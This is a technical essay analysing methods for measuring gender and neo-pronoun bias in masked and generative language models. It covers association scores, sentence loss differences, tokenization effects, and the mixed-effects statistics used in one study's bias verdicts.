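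The trait word shares probability with every other word that could fill the gap. In a similar test on StereoSet, Kaneko and Bollegala found that the models' top prediction matched one of the two expected words in only 2% to 3% of cases. They consider scores based on such predictions unreliable. But a low rate is normal when dozens of adjectives fit the sentence, and "compassionate" can still be twice as probable after "she" as after "he" without being the top prediction for either. The more serious concern is that ratios of very small probabilities may be noisy.

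The method also depends on the pronoun having enough influence on the rest of the sentence. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a BERT model on Dutch text and examined its internal representations of job titles. In sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"), the representation of the job often stayed on the male side despite the explicit "she". If trait words behave similarly, the reverse direction could miss an association that appears when the gendered word is hidden. However, they studied a single Dutch model and measured the representation of a visible word, not the probability of a hidden one.

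### Scoring the whole sentence

A masked model does not directly give the probability of a whole sentence. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, use the pseudo-log-likelihood instead. For "He is kind", the model predicts the missing word in "___ is kind", "He ___ kind" and "He is ___", and the researcher adds the log probabilities of the three original words. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, reversing its sign and taking the exponential gives the pseudo-perplexity, which Shrestha and colleagues also use to weight their sentences.

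The score is called "pseudo" because it is not a true sentence probability. The model predicts each word with all the others visible, so words that strongly suggest each other both receive high scores. Salazar and colleagues add that pseudo-perplexities are comparable only between models with the same token vocabulary, so BERT and RoBERTa cannot be compared directly. Dividing by the number of words instead of tokens reduces this problem.

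For a gender test, the main drawback is that the sum includes the raw probability of "he" or "she", which is affected by word frequency. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by scoring only the words the two sentences share and keeping the words that differ visible. In the empathy sentence, this method would leave both "her" and "lady" visible, because the model no longer has to predict the gender. For "He is kind" and "She is kind", the score is the reverse-direction score for "kind" plus a term for "is". In "People admire him because of his kind personality", only one of the six scored words names the trait.

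Nangia and colleagues also tried hiding all the shared words at once or hiding random words. They chose their method because it most reliably scored meaningful sentences above nonsensical ones. This is a sensible check of whether the score measures plausibility, but it does not show that a difference between "he" and "she" comes from the trait.

Kaneko and Bollegala's score, All Unmasked Likelihood, gives the model the complete sentence with no tokens masked and averages the log probabilities of the tokens at their own positions. The model could in principle copy each word, and RoBERTa predicted 99.54% of the tokens in CrowS-Pairs correctly. When they shuffled the words, accuracy fell to 80.82%, so the predictions depend on context. A second version of the score gives more weight to tokens that receive more of the model's attention, a measure of how strongly the model uses each token, so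 that words such as "the" count for less.

The choice of score affects the results. The table shows how often three models scored the stereotypical version higher across the 262 gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs. A model with no preference would do so for 50% of the pairs.

| Model | Only shared words scored, one hidden at a time | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.63% | 53.05% |
| RoBERTa | 58.40% | 58.02% |
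| ALBERT | 56.11% | 48.47% |

Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that the older score overestimates bias, and their own score agreed better with human judgements of which pairs were biased. But when almost every token is easy to copy, their score depends on very small differences in probability, and it is unclear how much these differences reflect gender associations. The average also includes the scores of the visible gendered words, without a prior to correct them.

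### Words that the model splits

Split words affect each of these methods differently, and whole-sentence scoring gives them scores that are too high. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) gives the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". When only one piece is masked, the other two make it easy to guess, even if "souvenir" is surprising in the sentence. In the paper's main set of test sentences, those with more tokens tended to get better scores, although longer sentences should on average be less probable.

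They recommend also hiding the later pieces of the same word. For "souvenir", the model then predicts "so" with no other piece visible, "uven" after "so", and finally "ir". Hiding all three pieces every time penalises split words too much. On a large test of grammatical sentence pairs, the choice of method changed BERT-base's accuracy only from 83.1% to 84.7%. It could matter more in a gender test if the model splits "seamstress" but not "tailor", because leaving the later pieces visible would give the feminine sentence an undeserved advantage.

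In Nangia and colleagues' method, a split trait word appears in both sentences, so neither gets an advantage of this kind. But the visible pieces can still hide a real difference. If most of "compassionate" is visible, the model can easily complete it after either "he" or "she", so the pronoun's gender has little effect on the score.

Shrestha and colleagues multiply the probabilities of a gendered word's pieces to calculate the association score. Multiplying them can exaggerate the trait's effect if a researcher hides all the pieces at once and reads each probability separately. Suppose a trait doubles the probability of a two-piece word from 0.01 to 0.02, and the pieces rarely occur in other words that fit the gaps. The probability of each piece also rises from 0.01 to 0.02, so their product rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004 and the association score is 1.39 instead of 0.69. If the word is feminine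 and the trait also doubles the probability of its unsplit masculine partner, the test shows a difference of −0.69 towards women, even though the trait affects both words equally. Revealing the pieces from left to right, as Kauf and Ivanova do, avoids this error but still fixes the number of tokens in advance.

Another solution is to score only one part of a longer term. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022), which applies Kurita and colleagues' score to household objects and rooms, uses "curtain" for "shower curtain" and "living" for "living room". Using a separate mask for each part did not improve the results. In a gender test, though, scoring only "dancer" for "ballet dancer" would include every other kind of dancer.

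The reverse direction depends instead on whether the trait words are single tokens. Hossain and colleagues could not use it with RoBERTa and ALBERT because these models split several of the occupation words into multiple tokens, and they left out the comparison of male and female names for the same reason. A researcher can avoid most of these problems by using only words that are single tokens in the model. This is easy for "he", "she", "mother" and "father", but it may exclude many rarer nouns and neo-pronouns.

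## Scoring a generative model: what a loss difference contains

A generative model assigns a probability to each token in turn, so a researcher can test it without hiding any words, by comparing its losses on sentences such as "My father is kind" and "My mother is kind". Shrestha and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in an appendix to their study of masked models. They kept the templates, trait words and statistical analysis, but replaced the association score with the loss of the whole sentence. They treated a lower loss as a sign of a stronger association between the gendered word and the trait word.

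The method comes from *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023), which used it to test how probable a model finds each pronoun. Each test item declares a person's pronouns, for example "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and continues with a sentence that has a gap for a pronoun. The researchers filled the gap with each of 11 pronouns and counted the version with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In a trait test, the pronoun's probability confounds the result, because the researcher wants to know about the trait.

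### The sign is reversed

A positive difference (masculine minus feminine) indicates an association with men in the masked-model scores, but with women when the scores are losses, because a higher loss means the masculine sentence is less expected.

The sign of the Llama scores is easy to misread in the study. The table of Llama results refers readers to the notes for the masked models, which define a positive score as bias against women. That definition gives the wrong direction for the Llama scores for men and women. Those differences are only 0.04 to 0.09 and not significant, so the error matters little here. The scores for neo-pronouns are much larger, and the same conclusion corresponds to about +8 for one masked model and about −1.5 for Llama.

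### The parts of a loss difference

If each word is one token, the summed loss is:

loss(he is kind) = −log p(he) − log p(is | he) − log p(kind | he is)

Subtracting the loss of "she is kind" gives three terms:

loss difference = log [p(she) / p(he)] + log [p(is | she) / p(is | he)] + log [p(kind | she is) / p(kind | he is)]

Only the last term depends on the trait word. It is positive if "kind" is more probable after "she is" than after "he is". The first term depends on how readily the model begins a sentence with each pronoun, so it would be the same if the sentence ended in "cruel" or "Norwegian". The middle term covers the remaining tokens. It is probably small for "is", but longer templates have more of these tokens, and some of them are gendered.

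In the following invented example, "kind" is 1.5 times as probable after "she is" as after "he is", but the "he" sentence has the lower loss.

| | Pronoun | "is" | "kind" | Sum | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He is kind", probability | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.002 | | |
| "He is kind", loss | 2.53 | 1.61 | 6.21 | 10.35 | 3.45 |
| "She is kind", probability | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.003 | | |
| "She is kind", loss | 3.22 | 1.61 | 5.81 | 10.64 | 3.55 |
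| Masculine minus feminine loss | −0.69 | 0.00 | +0.41 | −0.29 | −0.10 |

The model assigns "he" twice the probability of "she" at the start of a sentence, and this difference outweighs the effect of the trait. A researcher who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that the model links kindness with men.

The summed loss difference for a generative model corresponds to a masked model's uncorrected probabilities for "he" and "she". It still includes the generative model's general preference for one pronoun over the other.

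Evidence from real models suggests that it can be large. *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 models on sentences in which no word is strongly linked to either gender, as measured by pointwise mutual information in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. It compared the probabilities each model gave to the masculine and feminine versions of each sentence. For example, 22 of the models gave "We appreciate that he's here" a higher probability than the same sentence with "she's". The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences, where neutral means that neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

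Belem and colleagues call this gender bias in sentences without stereotypes. But they chose the sentences with a measure that corrects for pronoun frequency and scored them with one that does not. According to Hossain, Dev and Singh, "he" appears in 161.9 million documents of the Pile and "she" in 68.0 million. A model that reproduced this ratio of 2.4 in every sentence would never count as neutral, even if it had learned no other link between words and gender. The study is therefore good evidence that whole-sentence scores contain a preference for certain pronouns, but weaker evidence that the models have learned anything about men and women beyond how often people write about them.

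The term for the gendered word can also be dropped by accident. A generative model can predict the first word only if something comes before it. Llama's software normally adds a start marker, but GPT-2's does not, and the usual loss calculation then skips the first token. If a researcher compared "he is kind" with "she is kind", the same code would include the pronoun's loss for Llama but omit it for GPT-2. In "My father is kind", GPT-2 would skip only "my", so the result would still include the loss for "father".

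### Sum or average

Shrestha and colleagues do not say whether they summed or averaged the token losses. The formula in *MISGENDERED* doesn't specify this either, because it refers only to each model's loss function. Both teams used the Hugging Face library, whose standard loss for generative models is an average per token, so an average is more likely. Among other researchers, Belem and colleagues compare the log probabilities of whole sentences, whereas Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, divide by the number of tokens. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about identity groups in Goa, also describes a normalised sum for generative models.

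If both versions of a sentence have the same number of tokens, averaging the loss over tokens makes the difference smaller but cannot change its direction. Averaging can reverse the direction when one version has more tokens. Suppose one version has a total loss of 12 over three tokens and the other has a total loss of 14 over four. The first is about seven times as probable as a whole, but its average loss is 4.0, compared with 3.5 for the second, so the second seems to fit better.

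This can easily happen with split words, because the later pieces are often easy to guess from the first. An easy piece adds little to the total loss and lowers the average. "Ballet dancer" could get a lower average than "ballerina" for this reason, depending on how the model splits them. A sum, however, grows with every additional word, even "my" or "the". In the trait templates, gendered nouns need such a word but pronouns do not, so neither averaging nor summing treats "my father is kind" and "xe is kind" quite equally.

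Averaging over tokens also makes the trait term count for less in longer sentences. The trait term of 0.41 in the example adds 0.14 to the average difference in a three-token sentence, but only 0.05 in an eight-token sentence such as "People admire him because of his kind personality" (if each word is one token). The model could associate the trait with gender equally strongly in both. A small average difference therefore doesn't mean that the trait term is small. An average of 0.06 over seven tokens adds up to 0.42, and if all of it comes from the trait word, that word's probability differs by a factor of about 1.5.

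### Isolating the trait

The most direct remedy is to score only the trait word. In the example, this leaves +0.41, which correctly points towards women. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) uses this method for a masked model trained on clinical text. The study took sentences about patients' behaviour from hospital notes and changed only the description of the patient. The score is the change in a target word's log probability compared with the same sentence about a white man, so it excludes the probability of the description itself.

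If the model splits the trait word into pieces, the researcher can add their log probabilities. The pieces are the same in both versions. A generative model predicts each piece only from the text before it, so later pieces don't affect the scores of earlier ones, as they can in a masked model.

Another remedy is to subtract a baseline, the simplest being the loss of the sentence up to the trait. In the example, the loss difference between "he is" and "she is" is −0.69, and subtracting it from the total of −0.29 gives about +0.41 again. For a sentence that ends with the trait word, this is the same as scoring the trait alone. The baseline is equivalent to the prior in a masked model, because the probability of "he is" already includes every way the sentence could continue. The subtraction has to use summed losses. Averaging divides the loss of "he is" by two tokens and the loss of "he is kind"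 by three, so the pronoun term does not cancel.

A baseline can also be a complete sentence with a different ending, such as "he is here" and "she is here". Subtracting the baseline's loss difference also removes the pronoun's own probability, but it introduces any gender difference in the probability of "here". Averaging over many ordinary endings makes the baseline less dependent on any one word.

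Researchers can also compare traits with each other without correcting the losses. Suppose "practical" has a probability of 0.0010 after "he is" and 0.0008 after "she is". Its total loss difference is −0.92, compared with −0.29 for "kind". Both are in the direction of men, but both include the same pronoun term, so the 0.63 gap between them comes entirely from the trait words. "Kind" therefore leans further towards women than "practical" does. As with masked-model scores that lack a prior, this comparison does not show whether "kind" on its own leans towards women or men.

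Averaging over tokens can also distort this comparison. If the model splits "practical" into two tokens, the pronoun term of −0.69 contributes −0.17 to its average, compared with −0.23 for "kind". The two traits would then score differently even if neither were linked to gender. This error grows with the size of the pronoun term.

Scoring only the words after the gendered word does not solve every problem, as Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) show with Llama 3.1 8B in *The Missing Minimal Pair*. They compared the average log probability per token of the words after "Boys" in "Boys are good at math" with that of the words after "Girls" in "Girls are good at math". They then replaced "good" with "bad".

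| | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

These are log probabilities, so a higher number means that the words are more likely. Taken alone, the first row suggests that the model links mathematical ability with girls, while the second suggests that it also links a lack of ability with girls. One possible reason is that the model assigns higher probability to general statements about school subjects after "girls", regardless of their content. Stepanova and colleagues subtract the second difference from the first and get +0.15, so the model associates being good rather than bad at maths slightly more with boys, which is the opposite of what the first row suggests.

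They found such contradictions in 17% to 30% of the stereotypes they tested, depending on the model and language. They generate opposites without adding "not" wherever possible, because language models often handle negation badly. A trait test would therefore compare "kind" with a word such as "cruel". Shrestha and colleagues' lists are all positive, so even a trait-only score could reflect a tendency to describe one gender with adjectives of any sort.

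The double difference also has two drawbacks. "Kind" and "cruel" may differ in more than kindness, and the result doesn't show which word is responsible. A model that links "cruel" with men but "kind" equally with both genders would get a score with the same sign as a model that links "kind" with women.

Stepanova and colleagues also propose a score based on mutual information, which measures the strength of an association but not its direction. They treat the model as if it had to choose between the two attributes, and convert the average log probabilities into a share for each. In the maths example, the share for "good" is about 0.53 after "Boys" and 0.49 after "Girls". Mutual information measures how much knowing the group helps to predict the attribute. It is zero if the shares are the same for both groups and can reach one bit if the group determines the attribute. In this example it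 is about 0.001 bits. Because the score is never negative, opposite stereotypes do not cancel out when averaged. But the shares come from averages per token, so they are not the model's actual probabilities of choosing each phrase.

### Neo-pronouns in Llama

Neo-pronouns are a good test of what a raw loss difference measures, because they are so rare that the pronoun's own term in the difference should be very large. The table gives the average differences that Shrestha and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows how far each figure in the first column lies from that column's mean of −1.52.

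| Dimension | Masculine minus neo-pronoun | Feminine minus neo-pronoun | Distance from the masculine mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | −1.61 | −1.67 | −0.09 |
| Order | −1.56 | −1.60 | −0.04 |
| Resourcefulness | −1.42 | −1.51 | +0.10 |
| Serenity | −1.64 | −1.71 | −0.12 |
| Extraversion | −1.49 | −1.57 | +0.03 |
| Agreeableness | −1.39 | −1.44 | +0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.49 | −1.56 | +0.03 |
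| Emotional stability | −1.40 | −1.45 | +0.12 |
| Openness | −1.64 | −1.71 | −0.12 |

All the differences are negative, so sentences with neo-pronouns have higher losses, with effect sizes from 0.15 to 0.26. The researchers conclude that there is a medium to large bias against neo-pronouns in every dimension and that Llama associates these pronouns less strongly with the traits. They suggest that the model's generally poor handling of neo-pronouns might explain this.

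But the gap is nearly the same for all nine dimensions. None lies more than 0.13 from the mean, even though the trait words are as different as "talkative", "tidy" and "merciful". A rare pronoun would produce this pattern, because its own loss is part of every sentence's loss, whatever the trait.

A rough calculation shows that rarity could also explain the size of the gap. Hossain, Dev and Singh counted how many documents contain each pronoun in several collections of training text. They measured how often 19 models, from GPT-2 to the first LLaMA, used each pronoun correctly after someone had declared it.

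| Pronoun | Documents in C4 (millions) | Documents in the Pile (millions) | Correct use |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 552.7 | 161.9 | 75.4% |
| she | 348.0 | 68.0 | 76.3% |
| they | 769.3 | 180.4 | 34.2% |
| co | 172.0 | 27.7 | 2.1% |
| ey | 15.8 | 2.2 | 9.0% |
| vi | 12.9 | 2.2 | 1.0% |
| xe | 2.5 | 0.13 | 14.1% |
| ze | 1.8 | 0.18 | 9.5% |

In C4, a large collection of web pages, "he" appears in about 220 times as many documents as "xe". In the Pile, the ratio is about 1,200. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 5.4 and 7.1. If the pronoun's probability follows these frequencies, replacing "he" with "xe" adds 1.1 to 1.4 to the average loss of a five-token sentence through the pronoun's term alone. That is close to the observed difference of 1.5, without any contribution from the trait.

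The calculation is approximate. Llama was trained on different text, and most of the masculine words in the test are nouns such as "uncle" or "marquis", which are rarer than "he", so the gap should be smaller. On the other hand, many of the documents do not use neo-pronouns as pronouns. For instance, a top search result for "co" was a sign company's web page with the postal abbreviation for Colorado. "Co" and "vi" are far more common than "xe" in the table, but the models used them correctly much less often.

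The same calculation suggests that the losses are averages. If they were sums, a gap of 1.5 would mean that the neo-pronoun sentences as a whole were only about 4.5 times less probable, a surprisingly small difference for words that are hundreds or thousands of times rarer.

Three of the six templates widen the gap further because they contain a second pronoun. In the feminine version of one, "She is known for her kind personality", the model can easily predict "her" after "She". The neo-pronoun version needs a form such as "xyr", which is another rare word. Shrestha and colleagues hid the second pronoun when they tested masked models, but a whole-sentence loss includes it. They list only the subject forms of the neo-pronouns, so it is unclear which forms they used in these templates. If they used "xe" throughout, the sentences would be ungrammatical, which could also raise their loss.

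Even the small differences between the nine dimensions may have little to do with the traits. If the pronoun's term is 7.1, it contributes 1.42 to the average in a five-token sentence and 1.18 in a six-token sentence. One extra token in the trait phrase therefore changes the gap by 0.24, almost the full range in the table. Emotional stability, which has one of the smallest gaps, includes the longer phrases "at ease" and "not envious".

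None of this proves that Llama links traits equally with all genders. "Kind" could really be less probable after "xe is" than after "he is", and if the same were true of all the trait words, the gap would also be nearly constant. A researcher cannot separate this effect from the rarity of the pronoun using the raw losses, but could do so by calculating the losses on the trait words alone from the same model output.

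If the trait-only scores did show a gap, the next step would be to check whether the model had treated the neo-pronouns as referring to people. "Xe" is also the symbol for xenon, "vi" is a text editor and a Roman numeral, and "ze" is the Dutch word for "she". A model that doesn't recognise "xe" as a pronoun may not expect any human quality after "xe is". Comparing "xe is kind" with "xe is tired" or "xe is at home" would show whether the gap is specific to character traits. Another check would be to declare the person's pronouns first, as in *MISGENDERED*, so that the model has some reason to treat the word as a pronoun. The first LLaMA's accuracy on neo-pronouns rose from 16.5% to 64.7% when the prompt included 20 examples of correct use.

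The word list may also contain a mistake. Shrestha and colleagues say they took "co", "vi", "xe", "cy" and "ze" from *MISGENDERED*, but that study lists "ey", not "cy". This may only be a misprint. If they did test "cy", one of the five words in the neo-pronoun group was not a pronoun they intended to study.

### Neo-pronouns in masked models

The masked-model scores include a prior, so the rarity of a neo-pronoun should largely cancel out. The differences are indeed modest for all but the two ALBERT models. For the other five, the masculine score minus the neo-pronoun score lies between −0.19 and 1.70 for every dimension, and most effect sizes are small or negligible.

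ALBERT is an exception, with differences between masculine words and neo-pronouns of 7.40 to 8.52 in the base model and 2.50 to 4.12 in the large one. In the base model, trait words raise the probability of masculine words about 1,600 to 5,000 times as much as they raise that of neo-pronouns. The same model shows no gender bias between men and women in any dimension by the researchers' criteria. Shrestha and colleagues describe the effect sizes for neo-pronouns as small to medium in ALBERT-base and mostly small in ALBERT-large. Differences this large can accompany modest effect sizes if the scores vary widely between sentences.

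The researchers suggest that neo-pronouns were too rare in the models' training text, most of which dates from 2019 or earlier. This may well be part of the reason, but it cannot explain why ALBERT differs so much from BERT, because both were trained mainly on Wikipedia and a collection of books. In BERT-base, the largest difference from masculine words is 1.44.

As in Llama, the gap in ALBERT-base is large for every trait and varies comparatively little between them. Pronoun frequency alone is a less likely cause here because of the prior. One possibility is that a visible trait word indicates that the subject is a person, which raises the probability of "father" and "she" but not of a word that the model does not treat as a pronoun. Another is that, if ALBERT splits a neo-pronoun into pieces, multiplying their probabilities can exaggerate the effect of the trait, as it can with any split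 word. Testing adjectives unrelated to character would help to check the first explanation, and using only single-token words would help to check the second.

### How models split neo-pronouns

*Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) examined how byte-pair encoding splits pronouns. Forms of "he" and "she" averaged 1.20 tokens, with only "himself" and "herself" split in two. Forms of nine neo-pronouns averaged 1.87 tokens. They are split because they are rare.

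The subject forms "xe", "ze" and "ey" each remained a single token, but "xem" became "x" and "em", and "hir", a form that goes with "ze", became "h" and "ir". With this tokenizer, splitting would affect "people admire xem" but not "xe is kind". Llama 3.1 has a different vocabulary, so it may split other forms. If a test sums the token losses, each piece adds to the total, but if it averages them, a predictable second piece can partly hide how unexpected the first one was.

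Ovalle and colleagues also tested what Pythia, a family of generative models trained on the Pile, had learned about these words. They made sentences ungrammatical by adding a word such as "the" or "those" before the pronoun, then checked whether the model preferred them to the correct versions. For "xe", models of four sizes preferred the ungrammatical version in 85% to 95% of cases. For "he" and "she", the rate was between 3% and 24%, and was highest in the smallest model. The models evidently did not treat "xe" as a pronoun. This supports the suspicion that a high loss for "xe is kind" partly reflects a lack of grammatical knowledge, which would equally affect sentences with "xe" about the weather or a bus journey.

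To test whether splitting contributes to the problem, the researchers gave each form of a neo-pronoun its own token and trained the models further on text containing it. The models then used the pronouns correctly in up to 58.4% of cases, compared with 14.1% after similar training with the original tokens. Splitting therefore seems to make neo-pronouns harder to learn, as does their rarity. The experiment did not test trait words, so it cannot show how much of Llama's loss gap would remain with better tokens.

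*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested five more recent models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. It found clear improvements over the original *MISGENDERED* results for "he", "she" and singular "they", but accuracy on neo-pronouns was still inconsistent. It also reversed the task, giving models sentences such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and asking whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary. Models often struggled when the name suggested a different gender from the pronoun. In a trait test with named people, the name could therefore affect the result even when the sentence states the pronoun.

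## From scores to a verdict: significance, effect size and the meaning of zero

Testing a single trait dimension produces thousands of association scores. For conscientiousness in RoBERTa-large, Shrestha and colleagues scored 9,066 sentences. They reduced these scores to one average difference between masculine and feminine sentences, then checked whether the difference was statistically significant and how much of the variation in the scores gender explained.

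### The mixed-effects model

The average difference comes from a linear mixed-effects model, a statistical model that treats each score as a sum of several parts:

association score = baseline + gender effect + template adjustment + trait-word adjustment + remainder

Suppose the baseline for feminine sentences is 0.20 and the gender effect adds 0.50 for masculine ones. If scores in the template "my ___ is ___" are 0.30 lower than average and scores for "kind" are 0.40 higher, the predicted score is 0.80 for "my father is kind" and 0.30 for "my mother is kind". If the actual score for the "father" sentence is 0.95, the remainder is 0.15.

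The gender effect is the bias score. Statisticians call it a fixed effect because it is the specific quantity the researchers want to estimate. The two adjustments are random effects, which describe how much templates and trait words vary in general. Researchers treat the templates and trait words as samples because a language has far too many words and sentences to test them all, as Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) explain in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*.

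Both adjustments are random intercepts, so they shift masculine and feminine scores by the same amount. Because each template and trait word appears with both genders, the adjustments largely cancel out of the comparison. The bias score therefore stays close to the simple difference between the two averages, unless the sentence weights change it.

This helps interpret the study's two replications, both of which used versions of BERT-base. Bartl and colleagues (2020) had tested 60 professions, in three groups of 20 chosen from US labour statistics. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) had tested 104 gender-neutral nouns such as "chef", "painter" and "victim". Positive scores indicate an association with men.

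| Words tested | Original score | Mixed-model score | Effect size (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions with mostly women | −1.18 | −0.83 | 0.24 |
| Professions with similar numbers of both | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Professions with mostly men | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 104 nouns | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Shrestha and colleagues point out that their scores match the originals in direction and roughly in size, and that the effect sizes add information. But we would expect a close match if the random intercepts mostly cancel out. The one large change, from −1.18 to −0.83, probably comes from the weights. The replications show that the method reproduces older averages, but not whether its significance tests are right, because nobody knows the true answer for these words.

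### The rule for "unbiased"

Shrestha and colleagues call a model unbiased on a dimension if its bias score is not significant at the 95% level, or if the score is significant but R² is below 0.01, meaning that gender explains less than 1% of the variation. A score is not significant at this level if a difference that large would turn up in more than 5% of samples even when there was no real difference. For significant scores with a higher R², they follow the statistician Jacob Cohen's conventional thresholds, which count 0.01 to 0.09 as small, 0.09 to 0.25 as medium and 0.25 to 0.64 as large.

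They calculate R² with software described by Stoffel, Nakagawa and Schielzeth (2021), in *partR2*. It divides the variance explained by gender by the total variance, which also includes the random effects and the remainders. With equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences and a bias score b, this becomes:

R² = (b² / 4) / (b² / 4 + all other variance)

The rule measures a difference relative to how much the scores vary for other reasons. An R² of 0.01 corresponds to a bias score of about 0.2 standard deviations of that variation, and an R² of 0.09 to about 0.63. In the replications, the balanced professions and the 104 nouns have almost the same bias score, but the effect size is 0.13 for the professions and only 0.06 for the nouns, whose scores vary more.

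This can produce odd verdicts. For serenity, ALBERT-base has a score of −0.47 and counts as unbiased, while DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, has a score of −0.36 and counts as slightly biased towards women. By the formula above, the other variation has a standard deviation of about 5 in ALBERT-base and about 1 in DistilBERT. A standard deviation of 5 in natural logarithms means that scores typically differ from the average by a factor of about 150. Some of this variation could come from rare gendered words such as "marchioness", or from words that the model splits into pieces. If so, ALBERT-base counts as unbiased partly because the word list is noisy.

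The rule is reasonable because gender is not the main influence on a model's predictions if the scores for "uncle" and "nephew" differ far more than the average scores for male and female words. But erratic scores for rare words like "marchioness" could make R² negligible even if the model consistently scores common male and female words differently. Users are much more likely to write "she" or "mother" than "marchioness", so such a model could still treat most real sentences about men and women differently.

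### The missing random effect for gendered words

The mixed-effects model has random effects for templates and trait words but none for gendered words, although each gendered word recurs in dozens of sentences. The 9,066 conscientiousness sentences use 188 gendered words (94 pairs), an average of 48 sentences per word. If "uncle" scores unusually high for reasons unrelated to gender, this affects all of its sentences, and the analysis counts them as about 48 separate pieces of evidence about men.

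Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the problem with an example about cat food. A manufacturer tests two recipes on seven cats over 28 days and finds that they eat 92.9 grams of one and 107.2 grams of the other per meal. A simple test on the 56 meals gives a p-value of 0.09, which looks like modest evidence for the second recipe only if we ignore that many of the meals were eaten by the same cats. Feeding the same cat again gives more information about that cat but little about cats in general.

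In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark applied this argument to words. Psychologists already allowed for differences between participants, but many analysed their data as if the words in an experiment were the only ones that mattered. When two conditions use different words, a few unusual words can produce a difference between them. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) reports simulations in which ignoring one source of variation could, in extreme cases, raise the rate of false positives to at least ten times the intended level. Barr and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect and different words in each condition. Tests that ignored the variation between words gave a significant result 42% of the time with 12 words and 34% of the time with 24, instead of the intended 5%.

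Gendered words fit this description, because "uncle" is always in the masculine group and "aunt" always in the feminine one. If each word has m sentences and a share ρ of the variation comes from differences between words, then by a standard formula the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as a test on independent sentences would assume. With 48 sentences per word and a share of 10%, this factor is 5.7, so the true standard error is about 2.4 times the calculated one, and the false-positive rate would be about 41%.

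Matching words into pairs should reduce the problem somewhat. If "father" and "mother" are both common and both have high scores, much of the variation cancels within the pair. But an analysis benefits from this only if it uses the pairing, and its precision then depends on how much the difference between partners varies from pair to pair. Shrestha and colleagues report scores as small as 0.07 as significant. With 94 independent pairs, that would require the differences to have a standard deviation below about 0.35, so most pairs would have to show similar differences. This seems unlikely for pairs as unlike each other as "father"/"mother" and "governor"/"governess". Unless the researchers removed repeated words such as "lady", identical sentences also count as new evidence.

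For significance, the study names Welch's t-test, which compares two groups of independent observations, but does not explain how the researchers combined it with the mixed-effects model. If they applied the test directly to the scores, it would ignore the random effects for templates and trait words.

Adding a random intercept for each gendered word would solve part of the problem. Templates and trait words also need a random slope, which allows the gender difference to vary from one template or trait word to another. Barr and colleagues simulated psychology experiments with human participants and found that, when every word appeared in both conditions, analyses with only random intercepts gave false positives 44% to 50% of the time. These rates don't apply directly to trait tests, but the gender difference did vary widely between templates in BERT-large.

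Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, warn against adding every possible random effect. They accept that random intercepts alone can lead to false positives, but argue that the fullest model can miss real effects. This concern is fair for slopes across templates, because six templates are too few to estimate the variation precisely, but it is much weaker for gendered words, with 94 pairs available.

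Newer studies of language models do use random slopes. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures bias in how 24 models respond to requests that would shift power, includes random intercepts for prompts and models. Where the tested factor varies within models, it also includes random slopes, which let the factor's effect differ from model to model. A trait test could treat templates and trait words in the same way.

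A p-value is useful only for estimating whether the difference in association scores between men and women would appear with other words and templates. The same model gives the same score to the same sentence every time, so the scores contain no measurement error and a p-value adds nothing to the difference observed in the tested sentences. To generalise beyond those sentences, the analysis has to treat both the words and the templates as samples.

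### Weighting sentences by the model's own expectations

Shrestha and colleagues also give each sentence a weight of 1 divided by its pseudo-perplexity. This weight is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the sentence's tokens when the researcher hides them one at a time. It is 0.56 for "She is a considerate person" (pseudo-perplexity 1.8) and 0.07 for "She is a concerned person" (13.8), so the first counts almost eight times as much as the second.

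Weighting is meant to give more influence to sentences people might actually write. *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014) describes software in which weights represent how noisy each observation is assumed to be, with residual variance inversely proportional to the weight. The analysis therefore assumes that the "concerned" sentence has almost eight times the residual variance of the "considerate" one. This may be roughly true, since odd sentences can have erratic scores, but researchers should check it.

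The larger problem is that the weight depends partly on the association score itself. To compute the pseudo-perplexity of "my father is kind", the model has to predict "father" with "kind" visible. A higher probability for "father" lowers the pseudo-perplexity and also raises the association score, so sentences with a strong association tend to get more weight.

For example, suppose a test has two masculine words with scores of +1 and −1 for a trait, and two feminine words that both score 0. The unweighted average is 0 for both genders. If the masculine words have the same prior, the logarithm of the first word's probability is higher by 2. In a five-token sentence, this alone makes its weight about 1.5 times as large. The weighted average for masculine words is then about 0.20, a lean towards men that does not appear in the unweighted average. A similar shift could occur in either direction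 whenever one gender's scores vary more than the other's. A researcher could avoid this by basing the weight on the rest of the sentence or on the frequency of similar sentences in a corpus.

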